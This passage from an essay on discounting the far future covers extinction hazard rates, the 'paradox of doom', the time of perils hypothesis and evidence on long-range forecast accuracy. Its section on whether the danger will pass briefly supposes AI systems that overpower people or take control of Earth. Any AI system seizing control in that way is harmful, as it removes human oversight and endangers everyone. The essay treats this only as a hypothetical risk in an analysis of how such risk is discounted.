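| Years from now | Chance of survival if the hazard stays at 1 percent | Chance of survival if it falls to 0.01 percent after 50 years |
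|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60.5 percent | 60.5 percent |
| 100 | 36.6 percent | 60.2 percent |
| 500 | 0.7 percent | 57.8 percent |
| 1,000 | 0.004 percent | 55.0 percent |

If the hazard falls after the first 50 years instead of staying constant, civilization is about 88 times more likely to survive 500 years, and its expected future is about 6,100 years instead of 100.

### When nobody knows the rate

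No one knows the hazard rate for the next century, let alone for the next 500 years. When the rate is uncertain, analysts should average the discount factors that the possible rates imply, not the rates themselves. Weitzman (1998) showed this for interest rates in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*.

Suppose there is an even chance that the right discount rate is 0.1 percent or 2 percent a year. After 10 years, the two discount factors are 0.990 and 0.820. Their average is 0.905, which corresponds to a single rate of about 1 percent. After 500 years, the factors are 0.607 and 0.00005. Their average is 0.303, which corresponds to a constant rate of 0.24 percent. Averaging the rates instead would give 1.05 percent and a factor of about 0.005 after 500 years, which is more than fifty times too small.

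The higher rate has less influence over time because the value discounted at that rate shrinks to almost nothing. Nearly all the remaining value comes from the possibility that the lower rate is correct, so the combined rate falls towards the lower one.

For interest rates, this conclusion has been controversial. Greaves (2017), in *Discounting for Public Policy*, describes a puzzle that the economist Christian Gollier raised in 2004. Gollier asked what today's dollar will be worth in the future, rather than what a future dollar is worth today. In 500 years, a dollar grows to $1.65 at 0.1 percent and to about $20,000 at 2 percent. The average is about $10,000, which corresponds to a rate of nearly 1.9 percent. By this method, the combined rate moves towards the highest possible rate instead of the lowest. According to Greaves, most economists in the debate now accept something like Weitzman's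 conclusion, although they disagree about why it is right.

Hazard rates don't raise this puzzle, because averaging chances of survival is ordinary probability. If the hazard is equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 2 percent a year, the chance of surviving 500 years is the average of 60.6 percent and 0.004 percent, or about 30 percent. Anyone alive after 500 years would have very strong evidence that the hazard had been 0.1 percent.

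This depends on the hazard being fixed but unknown. If each year's hazard were instead equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 2 percent, independently of other years, the chance of surviving 500 years would be only 0.5 percent. Weitzman similarly notes that if interest rates tend to return to an average, his result holds only if they return to it very slowly.

Reasonable doubt about whether a promised reward will arrive may also explain some of the impatience that looks like pure time preference in psychologists' experiments. A known, constant hazard justifies discounting at a constant rate, but people in these experiments behave as if the hazard fell with longer delays. *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates* (Sozou, 1998) shows that someone who is unsure how high a constant hazard is would behave this way.

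### Does a higher risk make prevention less worthwhile?

Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Paradox of Doom* that a higher risk of extinction weakens the case for reducing that risk, because it means discounting the future more heavily.

In Growiec and Prettner's model, each person has a constant chance *m* of dying in any year, and humanity has a constant chance *M* of going extinct. They leave out all other reasons for impatience. A purely selfish person multiplies next year's benefits by (1 − *M*)(1 − *m*), because she doesn't care whether she dies alone or with everybody else. Someone who cares equally about her descendants can ignore *m* if births replace deaths, since her family will still be there to enjoy whatever she saves. But extinction would kill them too, so she multiplies by 1 − *M*. If she comes to think *M* is higher, she becomes less patient, and Growiec and Prettner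 conclude that she has less reason to pay for projects with distant benefits, including the prevention of extinction.

A simple case shows how this could happen. Suppose humanity receives a constant benefit *u* in every year that it survives. The expected value of the future is then

*u* + (1 − *M*)*u* + (1 − *M*)²*u* + … = *u*/*M*

If *M* is 1 percent, the future is worth 100*u*. Permanently cutting *M* to 0.9 percent raises this to 111.1*u*, a gain of 11.1*u*. If *M* is 5 percent, the future is worth 20*u*, and permanently cutting *M* to 4.9 percent gains about 0.4*u*. The same reduction of 0.1 percentage points is worth 27 times less in the more dangerous world, because the people it saves will probably die of something else before long.

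The paradox has some merit, but Growiec and Prettner overstate it. Their equations describe how people discount when *M* is fixed. Prevention appears only in their discussion of the results, where they admit one exception. If people believed that a measure would lower the risk, they could approve it and lower their estimate of *M* at the same time. Their examples are certain kinds of safety research and a pause in developing dangerous AI capabilities.

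This exception covers almost every case that matters, since nobody has a reason to pay for prevention they expect to fail. A high risk of extinction is a good reason not to build a railway that will take forty years to repay its cost. But a measure that reduces the risk makes the future more likely to exist, which must count as one of its benefits. Even the smaller gain of 0.4*u* amounts to more than three billion years of human life for a population of eight billion.

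It may also be easier to reduce a large risk than a small one. If the same effort would remove a tenth of the risk at either level, the gain at 5 percent is 2.2*u*, not 0.4*u*. The philosopher David Thorstad found in *High risk, low reward* (2023) that the level of risk can even make no difference. In his simplest model, every century has the same value and the same risk, so removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth a tenth of a century's value, whether the risk is 20 percent or 2 percent. Thorstad is arguing against the view that prevention is astronomically more important than tackling problems such as poverty, but he doesn't conclude that it is worthless.

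All these results change if the danger is temporary. Suppose the hazard is high for a certain period, then falls to 0.01 percent a year and stays there. The table gives the value of reducing the hazard in every year of that high-hazard period.

| How long the high hazard lasts | Cut from 1 to 0.9 percent | Cut from 5 to 4.9 percent | Cut from 5 to 4.5 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| For ever | 11.1*u* | 0.4*u* | 2.2*u* |
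| 50 years | 314*u* | 42*u* | 232*u* |
| 10 years | 92*u* | 63*u* | 323*u* |

Prevention is worth far more if the danger is temporary, because anyone who survives it can expect another 10,000 years. The paradox partly remains, since cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points is still worth less when the risk is 5 percent than when it is 1 percent. But if the danger lasts ten years and the same effort removes a tenth of the risk in either world, prevention is worth more than three times as much in the more dangerous one.

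Over 50 years the advantage reverses. With a 5 percent risk each year, humanity has only an 8 percent chance of surviving, and cutting the annual risk by a tenth raises this to only 10 percent. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20 percent chance of dying on each day of a weekend with one who faces the same daily chance for a year. The first should spend a lot on staying alive until Monday, but the second will almost certainly die whatever she does, so she might as well enjoy the time she has.

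### Will the danger pass?

The time of perils hypothesis, named after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan's, is the belief that humanity is in unusual danger now but will be much safer if it survives. Thorstad thinks that people who believe the present risk is high need this hypothesis if they also want to say that preventing extinction has astronomical value. The dangerous period would also have to be short. If the risk is 20 percent a century for two centuries and 0.1 percent a century afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries of human life. If the dangerous period lasts twenty centuries, the same reduction is worth less than half a century.

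Thorstad doubts that the dangerous period will be short. People who think we are in great danger usually blame powerful new technologies, and later technologies will probably be more powerful still. Sagan hoped that humanity would become wiser, and the philosopher Toby Ord hopes so too, but Thorstad finds few details about how this would happen or how it would reduce the risk enough. For example, if countries united and cared about everyone's safety, not just their own citizens', the largest countries would care about at most twenty times as many people as they do now. That would help, but the risk would have to fall by much more than a factor of twenty.

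Leopold Aschenbrenner argues on economic grounds that as people become richer, they should spend a growing share of their income on safety, because an extra dollar of consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. In his model, this can eventually drive the risk towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis, but he points out that in the model consumption causes the risk, whereas the risks from AI and engineered diseases come mainly from advances in technology. Safety research can also be dangerous, since a device that can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it. Aschenbrenner also assumes that societies will spend the best possible amount on safety, but each country would prefer to let the others pay.

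Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes. But Ord puts the existential risk over the next century at 1 in 10,000 from all natural causes and 1 in 6 from all causes combined. A few colonists on Mars would probably not be safe from an AI system that had taken control of Earth.

Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that AI itself will end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilization under the control of a single entity that can manage the other risks. This is the most important possibility for AI risk. Much of the danger might come from a single transition, when people build the first AI systems that could overpower them. If people kept control of these systems, they could use them to detect and stop dangerous ones built later. The yearly hazard could then fall within decades, without people becoming much wiser.

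But the risk might not fall far. Systems that are safe at first could become unsafe after later changes, and dangerous AI could become cheap enough for small groups to build. A government that used AI to suppress every other threat might become a permanent dictatorship, which would be another kind of existential catastrophe. Nobody has experience of such a transition, so it is hard to justify confidence in either outcome.

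Thorstad suggests that critics who oppose giving the far future great weight could appeal to a high risk of extinction instead of pure time preference. If that risk is 20 percent a century, a harm 2,000 years away keeps only about 1 percent of its weight, and the critic doesn't have to claim that later people matter less. But the critic has to be almost certain that the danger will never pass. In the earlier example, civilization had a 0.7 percent chance of surviving 500 years if the hazard stayed at 1 percent a year forever. If there is a 1 in 20 chance that the hazard will fall to 0.01 percent a year after 50 years, the chance of surviving 500 years rises to 3.5 percent. If the hazard is as likely to fall as not, it rises to 29 percent.

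## Do forecasts get worse the further ahead they look?

Forecasts usually get worse the further ahead they look, but how quickly depends on the subject, and hardly anyone has measured the decline beyond 25 years. Ord's estimate of a 1 in 6 existential risk covers the next century, a much longer period. If nobody can predict such risks at all, an estimate like his should barely change anyone's mind, however much they care about future people.

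In 2005, the psychologist Philip Tetlock published a book scoring experts' predictions about politics and economics. Some people cite it as conclusive evidence that expert accuracy declines towards chance about five years ahead. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked at the scores and found a smaller decline than that description had led him to expect. Only a few of Tetlock's ten-year forecasts had come due by 2005, and none of his 25-year forecasts had. Tetlock's later Good Judgment Project mostly asked about events one to six months away.

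### Why old predictions are hard to score

Muehlhauser, writing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, hoped to measure long-range accuracy by checking old predictions that looked at least ten years ahead. He learned very little from them, partly because many were too vague to check. For instance, forecasters in 1964 expected "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and it is unclear whether a chess program that beat the best human players would fit that description. By contrast, anybody can check a 1980 prediction that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000.

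Even precise predictions can be hard to check. One from 1967 predicted how many Americans would be aged 14 and over in 2000. Researchers found two sources for the true figure, but these disagreed substantially, and one covered only people aged 15 and over.

Forecasters also seldom said how confident they were. A forecaster whose predictions come true half the time has done well if she gave each one a 50 percent chance, but badly if she gave each one 90 percent. We also can't tell whether she was skilful or just chose easy subjects unless we can compare her predictions with those of a simple rule, such as extending the existing trend. Forecasters may not have tried very hard either. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, the organizers of even the best-known exercises never checked the results.

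Most arguments about long-range forecasting rest on anecdotes. Writers list famous failures or famous successes, but neither kind of list shows how often forecasters are right.

### Nuclear weapons and national borders

Tetlock's own long-range questions avoid most of these problems. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored judgments that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997. Both groups considered 21 possible nuclear powers, nearly all countries, and estimated the chance that each would declare itself a nuclear power and prove it with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated the chance that certain countries would lose territory to secession and that certain borders would move. By 2022 the researchers could score all these forecasts.

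About a third of the forecasters counted as experts on nuclear proliferation because they had worked on it professionally. Nine of the 1997 group counted as experts on borders and secession. The rest were highly educated generalists.

Tetlock and colleagues measured error with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability someone gave an event and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who gives an event a 90 percent chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. For comparison, they also scored a rule that always assigns the base rate, which is the proportion of cases in which a change occurred.

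| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear status:** base rate | 2 percent | 10 percent | 12 percent |
| Experts' error | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Non-experts' error | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Error of the base-rate rule | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| **Borders:** base rate | 10 percent | 13 percent | 23 percent |
| Experts' error | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Non-experts' error | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
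| Error of the base-rate rule | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Errors grew with distance in both subjects, by about 0.002 a year for nuclear status and 0.005 a year for borders. But the forecasters lost less skill than the raw scores suggest. More borders change in 25 years than in 5, and events are harder to predict when their base rate is closer to 50 percent. Even for someone with no skill who gave every border the true base rate, the error would have risen from 0.09 at 5 years to 0.17 at 25.

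A fairer measure is how far the forecasters beat the base-rate rule. On borders, their error was about a third lower than the rule's at 5 and 10 years, but only about an eighth lower at 25. The nuclear experts' error was two-thirds lower than the rule's at 10 years and one-half lower at 25. The five-year nuclear scores aren't very informative, because only one of the 42 possible changes had happened by then. The rule is also hard to beat, because it uses the base rates of the next 25 years, which nobody could have known in 1988 or 1997.

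The nuclear experts also remained good at telling likely cases from unlikely ones. In their 5-year forecasts, they gave an average chance of 58 percent to the change that happened and 3 percent to those that didn't. In their 25-year forecasts, the averages were 72 percent and 9 percent, so the gap was slightly wider. On borders, the non-experts' gap shrank from 33 percentage points at 5 years to 27 points at 25 years.

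However, a 25-year question in this study covers the whole period, including the first few years. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998 and North Korea did in 2006, so no change in nuclear status came more than 18 years after a forecast. Someone who foresaw in 1997 that Pakistan would soon test a weapon got credit for it at all three horizons. Predicting what will happen between years 20 and 25 would be a harder test.

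Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge the study's limits. They chose subjects that change slowly to give forecasters a fair chance, and they describe their method as "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". The samples were small and the forecasters worked quickly. The scale went up in steps of 10 percentage points, so anyone who thought a risk was 3 percent had to answer zero, and 65 percent of answers were zero. The researchers suggest that nuclear experts did better than border experts because the engineering of building a bomb is much better understood than the politics behind border changes.

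Their results for nuclear war show the risk of judging forecasters of rare disasters by past scores. In 1997 the nuclear experts gave an average chance of 11 percent that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years, and the others gave 18 percent. Nobody did, so the experts scored better. If a nuclear war had broken out between 2007 and 2022, they would have scored worse. For 100 years ahead, the two groups gave almost the same answers, 40 and 42 percent, so the experts' better record doesn't help us choose between them.

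The study also found an error that makes longer periods look too safe. If a border has a 10 percent chance of changing in each five-year period, its chance of changing at least once in 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent. Most forecasters who gave a five-year chance of 10 percent or more gave a 25-year chance lower than this formula implies. They may have stuck too closely to their first answer, although some may have expected the danger to fall over time.

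Averaging many people's forecasts can remove some of the error at long range. It improved accuracy most for forecasts 25 years ahead, where a simple average did slightly better than a more elaborate method designed to combine different people's information. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that forecasters disagreed at that range largely because of random error, which averaging cancels out.

They also fitted curves to the scores and extended them. On these curves, soon after 50 years, border forecasts become no better than always saying "50 percent", whereas nuclear experts still do better than that after a century. That is a low standard, because always saying 50 percent earns a score of 0.25, which is worse than the 0.17 earned by someone who knows only how often borders change. The researchers also had scores at just three horizons, which is very little to fit a curve to.

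### Economic forecasts up to 50 years

Economic records are long enough to test forecasts that look further ahead. *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Lunsford and West, 2024) tested six statistical models on 136 data series, such as inflation or interest rates in a particular country. Most series run from the 1870s to 2020. Lunsford and West began with the first 48 years of each series and used each model to forecast the average over the next 10, 25 and 50 years. Then they moved forward a year and repeated the process.

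Each forecast was a range meant to have a 68 percent chance of containing the true average, so a well-calibrated model's ranges would contain it about 68 percent of the time. The table shows the percentage that did in the median case, with the middle half of cases in brackets. The first row is for a model in which a series tends to move back towards its long-run average, and the second is for a "random walk", in which each year's change is unpredictable.

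| | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, inflation and other series that tend to return to an average | 70 (61–80) | 66 (53–78) | 54 (28–80) |
| Interest rates and other series that drift | 70 (58–77) | 72 (39–84) | 78 (44–89) |

Lunsford and West conclude that forecasters can find reasonably well-calibrated models for 10 and 25 years ahead, but they found none for 50. They had only four separate periods to test at 25 years. At 50 years, the data after the first 48 years of a series have room for at most two periods that don't overlap, so even a good model could look bad by chance. The 50-year result therefore doesn't show that economic forecasts break down somewhere between 25 and 50 years.

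Good calibration is also less impressive than it sounds, because a forecaster can achieve it by giving very wide ranges. It depends on choosing the right kind of model, too. If she had assumed that interest rates and similar series vary independently from year to year around a fixed average, her 68 percent ranges would have contained the true value only 13 percent of the time when forecasting 10 years ahead, and 4 percent of the time at 50 years. With a completely new technology, she wouldn't have a century of data for judging which assumption was safer.

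### How easy questions can hide a decline

In both studies, researchers compared the same subjects at every horizon. Many forecasting records mix different questions, which can make distant forecasts look better than they are.

Forecasters can appear to improve with distance, even if they get worse on every type of question, when more of their long-range questions are easy. Suppose they predict election results with an average Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.20 a year ahead and 0.25 ten years ahead. On population questions, such as whether a country will have more than 50 million people, they score 0.02 and 0.06. Suppose also that 80 percent of their one-year questions concern elections and the rest concern population, while the shares are reversed at ten years because nobody wants to guess the winner of an election so far away. Their overall score is then 0.164 at one year and 0.098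 at ten.

In 2022, Prieto reviewed the predictions of Open Philanthropy's grant investigators and found that their accuracy hardly varied with how far ahead they looked. Prieto suspected that the investigators avoided long-range questions that looked hopeless, but were willing to ask hard questions about the near future because most of the information for those was already available. David Bernard of Rethink Priorities, a research organization, quotes this as a possible real example of how the choice of questions can affect measured accuracy.

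A question's difficulty is hard to judge in advance, so researchers can't simply correct for it. Bernard instead compares forecasts of the same outcome made at different times. For example, someone can predict a deworming programme's effect on income in its tenth year using data from its first two years, a horizon of eight years, or from its first six, a horizon of four. The question is otherwise equally difficult, so any difference in error should come from the horizon. Statisticians call this method "question fixed effects". It requires at least two forecasts of each outcome, which many records don't have.

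### Eight development trials

Bernard applied this method to eight randomized trials of aid programmes in Latin America, South Asia and East Africa. They included cash grants, psychotherapy and deworming, and researchers had followed the participants for between 5 and 20 years. The forecasts came from a statistical technique called the surrogate index, which has three steps:

1. Take a separate group of people whose early and later lives are both on record, and train a model to predict later outcomes, such as income, from early ones, such as health or schooling.
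2. Use the model to predict the later outcomes of everyone in the trial from their early results.
3. Subtract the average prediction for people who didn't receive the programme from the average for those who did. The difference is the forecast of the programme's long-run effect.

Bernard then compared each forecast with the effect eventually measured in the trial. He expressed all effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much people normally differ, so that he could compare effects on income with effects on weight or height. The forecasts were on average 0.047 standard deviations too pessimistic, so he added this amount to each one to remove the bias. He used the remaining average squared error as his measure of forecast noise.

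Noise rose very slowly and roughly in a straight line, by 0.0009 a year. After 20 years, this increase would produce a typical error of about 0.13 standard deviations. The 95 percent confidence interval for the yearly increase runs from −0.0013 to 0.0031, so the data are also compatible with no increase.

In these trials, noise appeared to rise by 0.0026 a year when Bernard pooled all the questions without correcting for difficulty, almost three times as fast as with the correction. The long-range questions may have been harder than the short-range ones, although both estimates are too imprecise to be sure. The choice of questions can make the decline in accuracy look larger or smaller than it is.

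There is reason to expect other forecasts to lose accuracy faster than those Bernard studied. Researchers are more likely to keep following a trial for decades if it had large early effects, and the long-run results of such trials may be unusually easy to predict. Bernard's forecasts were also about individual people's health and earnings, which may change more slowly and regularly than politics or technology.

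### How much weight should a noisy forecast get?

A sensible person doesn't take a noisy forecast at face value, but combines it with what she believed beforehand, which statisticians call her prior. Bernard uses a model by Duncan Webb, based on a result by the economists Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson, to work out how much each should count:

weight on the forecast at year *t* = prior variance / (prior variance + noise variance at year *t*)

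revised estimate = weight × forecast + (1 − weight) × prior average

The prior variance measures how much she thinks the true effects of different projects vary. She mostly believes the forecast when these effects vary a lot and the forecast is precise (a weight close to 1), and mostly keeps her earlier opinion when the forecast is very noisy (a weight close to 0). These formulas assume that the forecast has no systematic bias and that both the prior and the noise follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions.

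Suppose the noise variance grows by a constant amount *c* each year, so that after *t* years it is *ct*. If we divide the top and bottom of the fraction by the prior variance, we get

weight = 1 / (1 + *kt*)

where *k* is *c* divided by the prior variance. Bernard set the prior variance at 0.054, which is how much the true effects varied across the trials. With noise growing by 0.0009 a year, *k* is about 1/60. After 60 years the noise is as large as the variation in true effects, and the forecast gets half the weight.

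The weight takes another 120 years to halve again, and then another 240. Under an ordinary discount rate, every halving would take equally long. The table compares this weight with one discounted at 1.22 percent a year, a rate chosen so that the two are equal at 50 years.

| Years ahead | Weight with steadily growing noise | Weight at a constant 1.22 percent a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
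| 50 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| 500 | 0.11 | 0.002 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.000005 |

The two columns are close for the first century, so someone with only 50 years of data might conclude that forecasts lose value at a constant rate. But at 500 years, a constant discount rate would give forecasts about a fiftieth of the proper weight, and at 1,000 years about a ten-thousandth. Sozou's work on uncertain hazards leads to a curve of the same shape.

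Bernard calculates that the weight falls to 10 percent after 561 years and to 1 percent after 6,168. His introduction gives 1,600 and 18,000 years, but these figures must be wrong because they would require noise to grow only about a third as fast as he measured. Recalculating from his stated values gives 540 and 5,940 years, which match 561 and 6,168 apart from rounding.

All these numbers come from extending a trend in 20 years of data into the remote future, which Bernard calls a "heroic assumption". At the upper end of his confidence interval, a forecast 50 years ahead would get a weight of 0.26 instead of 0.55. The shape of the trend matters even more over longer periods. The weight would fall to 0.10 after 68 years if noise grew in proportion to *t* to the power of 1.5, but only after more than 13,000 years if the power were two-thirds. The data are too limited to show which is closer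 to the truth.

### Noise doesn't always lower an estimate

As noise grows, an estimate moves closer to the prior. In Bernard's calculations it moves towards zero only because he assumed an average effect of zero. He thinks this is reasonable for a project chosen at random, since many social programmes achieve little. He says someone choosing among projects that an expert has already screened should assume a higher average.

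Suppose a project is forecast to produce 100 units of benefit in its sixtieth year, and we give equal weight to that forecast and to what we expected before seeing it. If we expected no benefit, we should now expect 50 units. If we expected 60, we should now expect 80. If we expected 140, we should now expect 120, which is more than the forecast.

The same is true of harms. Suppose engineers have good general reasons to think a type of dam is dangerous, but they also have a noisy forecast that one such dam will be safe for the next century. The noisier the forecast, the less it should reassure them. In Tetlock's study, forecasters lost much of their skill at predicting border changes as the horizon grew from 5 to 25 years, but the base rate of such changes rose from 10 to 23 percent. A forecaster who knew she couldn't tell which borders were more likely to change over 25 years should still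 have given a typical border a higher chance of changing in that time than in 5 years.

So we can't use 1/(1 + *kt*) as a general discount for distant dangers. Bernard's prior of zero is about what a project will achieve, while a person worried about a catastrophe needs a prior about how likely it is and how bad it would be. If she multiplies her estimate of the danger by 1/(1 + *kt*), she assumes that without a forecast she should expect no danger, and she needs a separate argument for that.

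The prior variance may also change with distance. Bernard kept it constant, but he points out that we may be less sure what a project will do in 500 years than in five. If the prior variance grew as fast as the noise variance, the weight on the forecast wouldn't fall at all. A reader named Vasco replied that the prior variance should shrink instead, because an action today can probably make much less difference in ten million years than in ten. In that case, distant forecasts would lose weight faster than Bernard calculated.

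An average of zero can also be misleading. Bernard gives the example of someone who thinks AI will turn out either very well or very badly. If she thinks a gain of 100 units and a loss of 100 are equally likely, her average is zero, even though she expects a large effect either way. If a noisy forecast doesn't change her opinion, she still thinks there is a 50 percent chance of disaster.

Bernard's model is easiest to apply to a project whose benefits have been forecast separately for each year. Efforts to prevent an existential catastrophe often aim instead to move the world out of a dangerous period and into a safer condition that lasts. Bernard thinks his model can still represent them as a stream of benefits over time, but he accepts that some people will prefer the philosopher Christian Tarsney's approach. Tarsney's *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* examines whether the difficulty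 of prediction defeats the case for focusing on the far future. His model allows for outside events that could end the safer condition. Using it requires estimating how often such events happen, which Bernard says is much harder to measure than the noise in his trials.

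## When are distant outcomes easier to predict than near ones?

Forecasters usually do worse the further ahead they look, but some distant outcomes are easier to predict than near ones. In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) gives the example of a traveller. Other people may have little idea where she is an hour after she sets out, but after five hours she will almost certainly have reached her destination.

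We can predict her later position only if we know where she is going and how long the slowest reasonable route takes, and only if she stays there once she arrives. If she were a courier who might leave again right away, her position after five hours could be as hard to guess as her position after one.

Even the traveller's position becomes harder to predict before it becomes easier. Suppose she wanders at random but is certain to reach her destination exactly five hours after leaving. The variance of her position after *t* hours is then proportional to *t*(5 − *t*)/5, which is 0.8 after one hour, 1.2 after two or three hours, and zero after five.

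Parfit made a related point in his argument against discounting for time. He accepted that predictions about the further future are often less likely to be correct, but added that many are more likely to be true of the further future than of the near future. He gave no example, but one is the prediction that the Eiffel Tower will no longer be standing, which is almost certainly false of next year and almost certainly true of the year 12000.

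An outcome can become more likely without becoming easier to predict. If the chance that the tower will be gone rises from 1 percent to 50 percent, we know less about whether it will be there. The distant date becomes easier to predict only when the chance climbs well above 50 percent.

### Events that only need to happen once

The simplest reason for a probability to rise with time is that an event has more chances to happen. The rule that Tetlock and colleagues applied to border changes works for any event whose chance is *f* every year, whatever happened in earlier years:

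chance by year *T* = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*

A 1 percent yearly chance of nuclear war gives a 63.4 percent chance of at least one nuclear war within 100 years. Adding up the yearly chances gives 100 percent, which is too high, and averaging them gives 1 percent, which is far too low.

This applies only to predictions that something will happen *by* a date. With the same 1 percent annual risk, the chance that the first nuclear war will begin *in* the hundredth year is less than 0.4 percent.

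A forecaster who gives the exact probability *p* of a yes-or-no event has an expected Brier score of *p*(1 − *p*). This is 0.25 when *p* is 50 percent and 0.09 when it is 10 or 90 percent, so events are hardest to predict when they are equally likely to happen or not.

In Tetlock's study, 23 percent of the borders changed within 25 years. If every border kept the same chance of changing, more than half would have changed at least once after about 66 years, and about 88 percent after 200. Over periods that long, someone who knew nothing about the countries could predict "this border will change" and usually be right. But some borders are much more stable than others, so the share that had changed would rise more slowly.

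But the effects of an event that happens before a given date may be gone by that date. A country that becomes a dictatorship in 2040 could be a democracy again in 2100. Knowing what will have happened by 2100 lets us predict the condition of the world in that year only if the change is permanent or nearly so, as it is with an absorbing state. Bostrom draws this contrast between extinction and what he calls a posthuman condition, meaning a level of technology or wealth that radically changes human life. The chance of having reached either one rises over time, but only extinction is sure to be permanent, because a posthuman civilization might later lose its technology or wealth.

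He uses similar reasoning against the idea that civilization could collapse and recover forever. If every cycle has some chance of ending in extinction or in a lasting escape from the pattern, the cycles will almost certainly stop eventually, unless that chance shrinks fast enough from one cycle to the next.

A pattern can be certain to end eventually even if the chance of it ending shrinks with each cycle. Suppose that chance is 1/2 in the first cycle, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third and so on. The chance that the pattern outlasts *n* cycles is then 1/(*n* + 1), which approaches zero as *n* grows. If the chances are instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, they shrink fast enough that the pattern has a 50 percent chance of never ending.

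### Weather and climate

Distant outcomes can also be predictable because random fluctuations average out. Climate scientists are often asked how they can predict the climate in 50 years when nobody can forecast the weather a few weeks ahead. The IPCC's *What is the Relationship between Climate Change and Weather?* (2007), an explainer from the United Nations' climate science panel, compares this with predicting deaths. Nobody can predict when a particular man will die, but in 2007 one could say with confidence that men in industrialized countries died at about 75 on average.

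The panel's other comparison is with coin tosses. In ten tosses, the chance that between 40 and 60 percent land heads is about 66 percent. In a hundred tosses, it is more than 96 percent, although each toss is just as unpredictable.

Weather forecasters and climate scientists also need different information. A forecast of next week's weather depends mainly on the current state of the atmosphere, and tiny errors in measuring that state grow quickly. The climate decades from now depends mostly on what modellers call boundary conditions, which keep the weather within a fairly narrow range. These include the shape of the Earth's orbit, the height of its mountains and the amount of carbon dioxide in the air.

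A particular day's weather can usually be forecast usefully only about two weeks ahead, though this limit may not be a law of nature. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) adjusted the starting conditions of 732 forecasts for 2020 from GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model, until the forecasts fitted the weather that followed. This cut the average error after ten days by 86 percent. In a smaller set of 61 forecasts fitted to 32 days of weather, some skill lasted for 33 days.

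Vonich and Hakim had to know the outcome to find these starting conditions, so nobody could have made the forecasts in 2020. They leave open whether anyone could find such conditions in advance. Their results suggest that much of the difficulty of forecasting is in knowing the starting conditions, which matters far less for predicting the climate in 50 years.

Weather and climate forecasts predict different things, so comparing them doesn't show that distant outcomes are easier to predict than near ones. *Why should I trust scientists’ climate projections for 50 or 100 years*, a page on the American website Climate.gov, contrasts the high temperature in Chicago on 15 August 2035 with the average August high there during the 2030s. The average is easier to predict, but that would also be true for the present decade. As with Bernard's forecasting records, a fair test has to compare forecasts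 of the same thing at different distances.

Hawkins and Sutton (2009), in *The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions*, come close to such a test. They took predictions from 15 global climate models under three greenhouse gas emissions scenarios, and compared the uncertainty about each decade's average temperature with the predicted warming since 2000. The ratio of uncertainty to warming fell for about 40 years and then rose.

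Uncertainty came from three sources, which changed at different rates:

- Natural fluctuations stayed about the same size while the expected warming grew, so they quickly became less important.
- Disagreement between the models grew over time, but at first more slowly than the warming.
- The choice of emissions scenario made almost no difference until about 2025, then became increasingly important.

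Relative uncertainty was lowest about 30 to 80 years ahead, depending on the region. The timing also depended on the baseline. When Hawkins and Sutton measured warming from the 1971–2000 average, which they thought more useful to planners, the dip in uncertainty was shallower.

The predicted temperatures themselves became more uncertain throughout the century. Suppose the expected warming is 0.2 degrees after ten years and 0.8 degrees after forty, with margins of error of 0.2 and 0.4 degrees. The later error is twice as large in degrees but half as large relative to the warming. A planner can therefore be more confident of substantial warming after forty years than after ten, but less confident about the exact temperature. Longer-range forecasts eventually lose this relative advantage, largely because nobody knows how much people will emit.

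### What physics rules out

Physical limits can make some statements about the remote future more reliable than many statements about next year. For example, we can be very confident that the fastest spacecraft in the year 3000 will travel more slowly than light, even though nobody can say what it will look like. Bostrom similarly thinks humanity's very long-term future may be fairly easy to predict, because cosmologists can study what will happen to stars and galaxies.

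Limits exclude possibilities, which Bostrom counts as a degree of predictability even if many possibilities remain. They are most useful for prediction when something is close to reaching them. The speed of light is little help in predicting how fast a spacecraft will be in 2030, because engineers have no hope of getting near it by then. It would be much more useful for predicting the speed of spacecraft built by a civilization that had been improving them for a million years.

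### A random walk, a return to average and a one-way door

How uncertainty changes with distance depends on what happens to the effects of each random event.

In a random walk, every shock has a permanent effect. If the shocks are independent and have the same variance each year, the variance after *t* years is *t* times the variance after one year, so it grows without limit. Share prices behave roughly like this over short periods.

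In a process that returns to its average, old shocks fade. Hitchcock, in *STAT 520*, a set of lecture slides on forecasting, works through a series that is expected to keep about 57 percent of its distance from the average at each step. Each new shock has a variance of 24.8. After *t* steps, the variance of the forecast error is

24.8 × (1 − 0.57^(2*t*)) / (1 − 0.57²)

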